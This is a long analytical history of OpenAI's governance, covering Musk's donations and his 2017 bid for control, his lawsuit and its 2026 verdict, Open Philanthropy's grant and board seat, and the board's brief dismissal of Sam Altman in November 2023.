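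In May of that year Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, sent Musk an email that later came out in court. Altman had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. In June he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology. A January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, treats these aims as undisputed.

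Altman's argument resembles Thiel's from 2007. Its weakness, which angered Hassabis, is that a new competitor gives everyone a reason to hurry. Musk doesn't seem to have worried much about that. In a private email in February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Altman also suggested a five-person governing board made up of Musk, himself, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything in the email, but Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never joined. OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher they had hired away from Google, ran research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, ran engineering.

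### A billion dollars, and what arrived

The announcement said that donors including Thiel and Hoffman had committed $1 billion. The number came from Musk, who had told Brockman in November that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and had promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to OpenAI's (2025) motion in Musk's lawsuit. Musk gave about $38 million of that, or a little over a quarter, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Fortune (2025) gives a higher figure, around $45 million. The $38 million included $12.7 million in office rent. The remaining $25 million or so equals five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017.

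Taken literally, his promise would have cost him about $900 million. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that he had never delivered a promised $1 billion. That argument is a bit unfair, because the announcement said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years. He stopped the quarterly payments in 2017, long before a charity of that size could have used a billion dollars.

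Musk was a donor to OpenAI with one vote on its board, though press reports often call him an investor. His practical influence came from his donations. OpenAI received an average of about $27 million a year from all donors, and while Musk was paying $5 million a quarter, his share came to $20 million a year. If he left, OpenAI would have to replace that money quickly.

### The quarrel of 2017

By mid-2017, all four founders thought that AGI would take more money than donors would ever give. They discussed setting up a company that could sell shares, and the discussion soon turned to who would run it. According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk wanted control and the others disagreed.

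In the emails, Musk proposed that the company start with seven directors. Holders of ordinary shares would elect three of them, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The first investors would appoint the other four, and Musk would hold most of those investors' stake. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to about twelve people, or sixteen "if this board really matters for deciding the fate of the world".

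Four appointees are a majority on a board of seven, but on a board of twelve they would need three more votes to pass anything. Musk's plan to expand the board would therefore have ended his control if he had carried it out. Until then, though, his appointees could presumably have decided whether the board grew.

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that although he said he didn't want to control AGI in the end, he had shown during the negotiations that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They reminded him that he had helped start OpenAI because he feared Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator, and said it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become one. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

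Musk answered that day that he'd had enough. He said they could either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would not pay for it until they promised to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". The next day Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Musk had some grounds for suspicion. Brockman kept private notes, which the ruling on FindLaw quotes. In September he called the dispute "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that if they changed the company's form three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Brockman may not have meant everything he wrote to himself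 during a stressful negotiation, but his notes about the nonprofit still differed from what he was telling Musk.

### Leaving the board

In early February 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker "as its cash cow". He argued that only Tesla had any hope of competing with Google. The others at OpenAI turned him down, and he resigned from the board on 20 February. OpenAI's public explanation was that Tesla was doing more AI work of its own, which might create a conflict of interest. This was true, but it left out Musk's recent attempt to remove that conflict by joining the two organisations.

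After Musk left, the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky, whose seat had come with Open Philanthropy's grant the year before. Musk had been one of five directors, so he could not have outvoted the other founders, and when he wanted something they opposed, all he could do was stop funding OpenAI.

That didn't work either, because the other founders found money elsewhere. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary whose investors could earn a capped return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about 26 times as much as Musk gave in total. His withdrawal may have made outside investment more urgent, though Brockman's notes suggest the others wanted a for-profit company regardless. Musk had not reserved the right to block one. A written condition on his gifts, or a clause in OpenAI's charter requiring his consent to a for-profit subsidiary, would have given him that right.

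Musk kept paying rent for OpenAI's offices after he left the board. These payments made up nearly $10 million of the $38 million he gave OpenAI, and the last was in September 2020. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, but he answered neither. When the press covered the subsidiary, he asked Altman to say explicitly that he had no financial interest in it.

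When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew of them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent for a closed, for-profit one.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a larger one in federal court in August. The federal case grew to 26 claims, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed 13 of them early on. The most important remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. A gift for a specific charitable purpose can create a trust that obliges the recipient to use the money for that purpose, but a gift to a charity's general funds does not. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

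OpenAI replied that he had given nothing directly. Most of the money had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms like Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund where to send it. OpenAI added that its tax filings listed no gifts with conditions.

In March 2025 the judge refused to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and saw evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In January 2026 she held that Musk could sue even though he had donated through intermediaries, and she left for trial the question of whether he had attached conditions to his donations.

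The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk had by then dropped his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) listed the two remaining claims against OpenAI as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Nine jurors advised the judge, who had the final decision. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit to get his money and then enriched themselves. PBS reported that the other founders said he had known about the plans all along.

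On 18 May the jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They took about two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, so it is easy to see why the jurors thought he knew enough to sue by those dates.

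Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). He is right that it settled nothing about OpenAI's conduct. Jurors were instructed on the verdict form to skip the other questions once they found that a claim was filed too late, so no court has decided whether his gifts carried conditions or whether OpenAI broke them.

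Musk promised to appeal, but he normally can't do so until the lower court has finished with the case. On 19 May, his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that reviewed the case after its August filings, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal. The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for harassment have yet to be decided. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about the antitrust claims because competition in AI is so fierce. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that she appointed a retired federal judge in July to seek a settlement. Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate antitrust case, in which they settled with Apple in September, according to Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust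 Claims*.

### Concern or control

The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that OpenAI's lawyers told the jury the lawsuit was a competitor's tactic, which Musk denied. He does compete with OpenAI. He founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which its board rejected. But a commercial motive for suing in 2024 doesn't show that he had one when he helped found OpenAI in 2015.

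The early evidence mostly supports his account. He called AI dangerous before he had an AI laboratory. Neither the $10 million he gave for safety research nor the rent he paid for OpenAI after leaving gave him control of anything, and he took no shares in the subsidiary. He sounds frightened in his private emails about DeepMind, and he had no obvious reason to fake that fear to Altman and Brockman, who already agreed with him.

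The terms Musk asked for in 2017 are harder to reconcile with his worry about AGI, though they don't contradict it outright. Someone who believes that AGI could end humanity, and that he is more careful than the people likely to build it, will want to control it because he is worried. From his quarrel with Page onwards, Musk's complaint was always partly about who would be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever asked him to accept that other people had equally good reasons to fear him. It counts in his favour that he offered to keep funding a nonprofit in which he had one vote. But he never resumed his quarterly payments after the others agreed to keep the nonprofit, and five months later he was proposing to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

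His conduct at xAI is better evidence, because there he had the control he wanted. He incorporated the company in Nevada as a public benefit corporation on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause, which he signed. By May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI in state court for abandoning its mission, xAI had given up its public benefit status. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, but it didn't publish a report on the model's safety testing until August.

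## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the board seat that came with it

In March 2017, while Musk was still co-chair of OpenAI, Open Philanthropy announced that it was giving the laboratory $30 million in three equal yearly instalments. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. His seat was the main reason for the grant, whereas Nosek's seat at DeepMind had come with a fairly ordinary venture investment.

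Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money would fund. It thought the money would probably do some good too, but the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Karnofsky and one other director, whom neither organisation named, would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), careful study of the policy problems AI might cause, and good basic research.

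Open Philanthropy did not announce any right to block a decision, choose Karnofsky's successor or recover its money if OpenAI changed course. It did not have a shareholder's votes either. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune paid for the grant, do not own a stake in OpenAI, and neither does their foundation.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to whoever was likely to build transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It was looking for an organisation outside universities and government that was explicitly trying to build it, advancing the field and employing top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Google had owned DeepMind for three years by then, so probably only OpenAI could offer a board seat.

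Vicarious might have qualified too, but Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew too little about the company, which published less than the others. This is odd because Moskovitz had joined its board in 2012. Presumably his duties as a director kept him from sharing what he learned there, even with the people who advised him on his giving.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people, and said that explaining all its reasons would be prohibitively difficult. One was that it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It doubted that anyone could plan well ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with OpenAI, which would be useful in many situations, to a bet on one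 line of research.

Open Philanthropy correctly forecast OpenAI's importance, which was far from obvious in 2017. Its view that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with it is more debatable. It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By March 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements, but it expected that new ones might come up.

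### How much $10 million a year was

These are the nonprofit's finances in those years, in millions of dollars, from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*:

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

Open Philanthropy offered almost as much per year as OpenAI had spent in 2016. If it paid on schedule, it supplied 30% of OpenAI's donations in 2017, 20% in 2018 and 30% in 2019, or about a quarter over the three years. Musk gave less in total than Open Philanthropy, about $25 million, not counting the office rent he covered.

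Open Philanthropy usually avoided funding too large a share of an organisation's budget. It wrote that it was comfortable in this case because OpenAI had significant funding from other sources. That was true in March 2017, but less so after Musk stopped his quarterly payments that autumn.

### Housemates and in-laws

Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married that August.

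Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but doing so did not remove the problem. It had relied "in large part" on its technical advisers when it concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the laboratories that mattered, and it had consulted them again about the grant. At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI laboratories and to safety groups.

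The same ties made Karnofsky an awkward overseer. By 2018 Amodei was OpenAI's research director, so Karnofsky, a director with special responsibility for safety, was overseeing research that his brother-in-law led. Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI too. These relationships may have made Karnofsky better informed, since he could hear at home what executives left out of the board papers. Open Philanthropy had counted the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage, but that advantage would last only as long as the Amodeis stayed at OpenAI.

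Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board while they ran a competitor, and his duty of loyalty to OpenAI would have made it hard for him to take part in any discussion of research plans or hiring. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that he resigned that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest because of his wife's role. Nobody announced the resignation at the time, and its exact date is unknown. Anthropic had announced its first investment round in May, so he seems to have stayed for some months after the conflict became obvious. Moskovitz, the main funder behind Karnofsky's seat, had also invested in that round. Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since January 2025.

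### From Karnofsky to Toner

On 8 September 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining its board. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The announcement mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy but not Karnofsky or his seat. In October or November, OpenAI took his name off the list of directors on its website and added hers. The tax filing for 2021 lists both, but it includes everyone who served at any point in the year, so it doesn't show whether their terms overlapped.

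Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner, based on the timing and her time at Open Philanthropy. The Australian Financial Review reported in November 2023 that Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, which makes the inference fairly safe. But his invitation alone did not put her on the board, and it is still unclear whether the other directors felt obliged to accept his choice or wanted her themselves. Altman and Brockman both praised her in the announcement.

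Open Philanthropy probably no longer had any right to the seat. The seat appeared permanent to Loeber, but a commenter on his post said the deal had covered only three years. Open Philanthropy's announcement gave a term for the money but not for the seat. Karnofsky later described the seat as being "for a few years", which fits the commenter's version better. If the commenter is right, the arrangement ended in 2020, and Karnofsky stayed for another year or more because his colleagues were content to keep him.

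Toner had left Open Philanthropy by early 2019, and as a director she owed her loyalty to OpenAI's charitable purpose, so she was not Open Philanthropy's delegate. She was still connected to it, because it had paid $55 million to set up the centre where she worked. Most critics of the grant think it bought too little influence, but Loeber thought people connected to Open Philanthropy had too much by 2023, when OpenAI had only six directors. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both sat on the advisory board of an AI governance institute that Open Philanthropy had mostly funded, and he argued that they were likely to vote the same way.

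Both voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy had no power to name replacements. Christiano, one of the two housemates from the 2017 disclosure, now sits on the board of the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Nothing suggests that he got the seat because of the grant.

### What Karnofsky did with the seat

The biggest decision of Karnofsky's tenure was to create the capped-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI announced it in March 2019, four months before Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. Altman pointed out that the investment was cash and not just credit for Microsoft's cloud service, according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019).

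By then Karnofsky's vote counted for less. He was one of four directors after Musk left in February 2018. Reid Hoffman joined in March and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, in April. OpenAI named eight directors when it announced the subsidiary, though its homepage had a slightly different list that day. In about a year, Karnofsky's share of the votes fell from a quarter to an eighth, and the number of allies he needed to pass a motion rose from two to four.

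No public record shows how Karnofsky voted on the subsidiary or on Microsoft's investment. He may have opposed them, supported them, or supported them in return for safeguards such as the cap. He stayed on the board for more than two years afterwards, so he probably did not think the change betrayed OpenAI's mission. He had a decent reason to accept it. Open Philanthropy had wanted the seat because OpenAI was one of the few laboratories that mattered, and OpenAI would soon have lost that position if it could not pay for computing power.

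The change also weakened whatever leverage Open Philanthropy had through its money. It had planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one at the end of the third year, to help it decide whether to renew the grant. A director whose organisation might provide another $30 million has some influence in an argument about safety. After Microsoft's investment, OpenAI could easily do without that money. OpenAI's nonprofit received only $2.7 million from all donors in 2020, so Open Philanthropy cannot have kept giving at the old rate. If Open Philanthropy carried out the deeper review, it has not published the result.

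Moskovitz wrote in a reply on an online forum that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and that he wasn't sure how much he could legally share. Another user remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Outsiders cannot check this second-hand account.

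Karnofsky discussed the grant with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks of AI than the company that would otherwise have been in its place. He said much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript garbles his overall verdict. He seems to have meant that the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones, though one reader took him to be very uncertain. In his answer, he gave no example of a decision he had changed.

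In 2017 Open Philanthropy sensibly decided to judge the partnership by whether it made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. OpenAI did alignment research during Karnofsky's tenure, and Christiano led a team working on it. But he was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it is hard to credit the board seat with his work.

One forum user thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Another replied that the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, and the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the amount would grow 311-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 level would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 level. Karnofsky had also left the board well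 over a year before the promise.

He may not have known everything about OpenAI's governance even while he was a director. In 2022, someone brought up OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which bar former staff from criticising the company. He replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. News reports in 2024 revealed that it did. Directors rarely read the paperwork that departing employees sign, but he had more reason than most to ask about it because he had special responsibility for governance.

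### Whether the grant was a mistake

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, have argued about the grant since Open Philanthropy announced it. Some thought at the time that the money should have gone to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A later critic estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation of that size for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget.

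Open Philanthropy had hoped that a leading laboratory would make safety research look more respectable. Critics commonly complain that the grant instead lent OpenAI credibility, and so encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs there, including jobs making its models more capable.

One of the grant's defenders, who thought it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, agreed that this was the main risk. This user roughly estimated that people with such motives at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The user did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there, but if it was responsible for even 1% of the effect, it brought powerful AI forward by two to eleven days. Whether the grant was still worthwhile depends on what the board seat achieved, which nobody can measure. In the same discussion, one person called a 0.001% faster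 race an amazingly good trade for a 5% greater focus on alignment at OpenAI. Another would have refused the trade if the race became 0.1% faster, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind.

Critics also say that the money sped up the race. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI did not need the grant and that there was effectively no chance it would have failed to start without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and set up its for-profit company sooner, or that its other donors would have given more. He remembered Altman's attitude as an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", and he hoped that taking part had slowed the race.

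This answers a claim that few critics make. They mostly accept that OpenAI would have existed, but think that with less money it might have done less research or accepted worse terms from investors. One of them compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. OpenAI's donations from 2016 to 2020 came to about $133 million, enough for 133 draws, and the chance of at least one success is

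1 − 0.99¹³³ ≈ 73.7%

Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, there would have been 103 draws, and the chance would have fallen to 64.5%. The critic made up the 1% to illustrate the argument, so the nine-point difference isn't a real estimate. But a grant of this size could matter if research is as much of a lottery as the critic thought. Moskovitz didn't think it was. He had watched Vicarious raise money repeatedly on a good story and modest milestones, and assumed OpenAI could have raised a smaller sum the same way.

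Evidence from OpenAI makes his answer look too confident. The answer fits March 2017, when Musk was still funding OpenAI. But OpenAI (2024) has said that after Musk stopped, Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under half. It ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million, by which time Open Philanthropy should have paid it $20 million. Without that money, OpenAI would have had to find another donor, borrow or cut its spending.

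OpenAI needed money, but not necessarily from Open Philanthropy. Hoffman's help suggests that Altman could get money from a wealthy friend in an emergency, but the disappointing fundraising of 2018 suggests that he had few such friends. Less money might also have changed who controlled OpenAI. Musk was using his donations as leverage in late 2017, and without Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year, the other founders would have found it harder to refuse his terms or, a few months later, the merger with Tesla. This is speculative, but no more so than assuming that a poorer OpenAI would have done the same things more slowly.

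Another criticism is that Open Philanthropy failed to secure the seat for the long term. One forum user thought the original decision was not so bad, but that losing the seat had destroyed the deal's value. A lasting seat would still have been only one vote, and OpenAI might have refused to promise one to a donor. But Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to nominate Karnofsky's successor, or for a veto over any for-profit company, which Musk had also failed to reserve. Its bargaining position was best in March 2017, when each instalment it offered was nearly a year's budget for OpenAI. By the summer of 2019, OpenAI had little reason to agree to either request.

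## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and its aftermath

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the existential-risk community. Toner had succeeded Karnofsky, whose seat came with Open Philanthropy's grant. This is the only one of the cases in which directors from that community removed the head of an AI company, the strongest action a board can take. By the following Tuesday night, Altman was set to return, and Toner and McCauley were set to leave the board.

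### Why four votes were enough

The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including the capped-profit subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. It had no shareholders above it, and the directors chose their own successors. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into the subsidiary by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026). Altman had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so he had no shares to use against the board. The independent directors held no equity either, according to OpenAI (2023), so they had no financial reason to keep a successful chief executive.

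The board had also shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's company Neuralink) and Will Hurd (a former congressman) left, and nobody replaced them. The remaining members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. A majority now required four votes instead of five, and four members wanted Altman out.

Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman alone, and they don't seem to have started the process. Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit that it began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

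### From Friday to Tuesday

The only reason the directors gave in their announcement on Friday was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but said he would stay at the company. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures that evening, including Jakub Pachocki's, the director of research.

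Throughout the weekend, the directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, while staff heard his side. McCauley testified that the directors were getting reports of calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati, whom the directors had chosen to run the company, was soon working to bring Altman back. During those days he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

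On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. That night Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter calling on the directors to resign and bring Altman back, and threatening to follow him to Microsoft if they refused. Nearly all of the company's roughly 800 employees signed it, Good Morning America reported. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The purchase was not expected to go ahead at that price if the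 staff left.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer, according to Fortune (2023), but gave up the position the next year. The old directors secured two concessions from Altman and Brockman, who had to stay off the board for the time being and accept an outside review.

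### Was it about safety?

The directors who dismissed Altman have described more ordinary reasons than those in the popular story, in which cautious directors removed him for building dangerous technology too fast. Toner testified that they acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not on any one event. She learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not knowing much. In a May 2024 podcast, she had also said that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

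McCauley made similar complaints. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman denied intending to deceive anyone. He told the court he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider.

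These witnesses were testifying two and a half years later, in a case where Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest. But the outside review, finished in March 2024, reached much the same view of the directors' motives. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the Friday announcement had described the directors' reasons accurately, and that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

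OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report. The committee that hired the firm consisted of Taylor and Summers, who got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to prefer a finding that the company's products were not the problem. That finding is still probably right, because it agrees with what the directors who dismissed Altman said in 2023 and have said since.

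Safety did matter to the directors, though less directly. One of the board's warning signs was a deployment of GPT-4 in India, and McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them have no good way to judge whether a model is safe to release, so worry about existential risk may lead them to dismiss him for a lack of candour. But there is no sign that the board was trying to stop a particular model.

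### What could leave

The four directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them. They lost because their authority covered only the legal entity, and most of what made it valuable could go elsewhere.

The staff could resign at any time, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers. Much of the money Microsoft had promised was reportedly still unpaid, and the investors in the pending share sale could decline to buy.

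Each of these threats would have been weaker alone. Without Microsoft's offer, many of the angry researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI, and the rest would have scattered among a dozen employers. Microsoft would have hired only two executives if the researchers had not been willing to follow them. Together, the threats made it possible to rebuild the laboratory within weeks at a company that had plenty of computing power, a licence to OpenAI's technology and no nonprofit in charge.

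That took away the board's last resort of closing OpenAI down. The New York Times reported during the crisis that Toner had told executives OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She had a point legally, but destroying OpenAI would have moved its research to Microsoft, and a director who feared AGI had little reason to think that would be better.

Some of the staff had reasoned the same way. Campbell, a former employee who had worked on long-term safety, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of affection for Altman than the number of signatures suggests, although its threat was just as effective whatever the signatories thought of him.

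### Whether the directors simply handled it badly

A common view is that OpenAI's structure was mostly sound, and that four inexperienced directors mishandled a dismissal that a competent board would have managed successfully. WilmerHale's findings give this view considerable support. The directors acted in a hurry, warned none of the important people outside the board, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. They did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

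The best evidence for this view is that the directors lost their own allies. Sutskever had brought the complaints to Toner, and Murati had similar ones, but within three days both supported bringing Altman back. If the directors had first written out their case and made sure both would defend it to the staff, the letter would surely have had fewer signatures. Shear might also have defended the case if they had shown him any evidence for it.

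The secrecy was partly deliberate, though. Toner said in her podcast interview that the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected what was coming. If they had called Microsoft and spent a month preparing, he would have had a month to do that. A fuller explanation might also have disappointed people, because the directors could describe a pattern of half-truths and omissions but no single act that would shock an employee who was about to sell shares. This is Moskovitz's point that it is hard to remove someone without a smoking gun.

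Better preparation might well have been enough in 2023, but OpenAI's structure determined how much damage the board's mistakes did. A board that bungles a dismissal normally faces bad press, some resignations and perhaps a lawsuit. At OpenAI, Microsoft could take in the entire workforce, so the directors needed the consent of both Microsoft and the staff, though neither had a formal right to be consulted. Investors in other laboratories took notice, and Anthropic gave its own investors some assurances about its trust. The problem has probably got worse at OpenAI, because employees with shares now have far more to lose from a fight between the board and a chief executive whom investors like. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the company was worth $852 billion in May 2026, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

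### The new board and the restructuring

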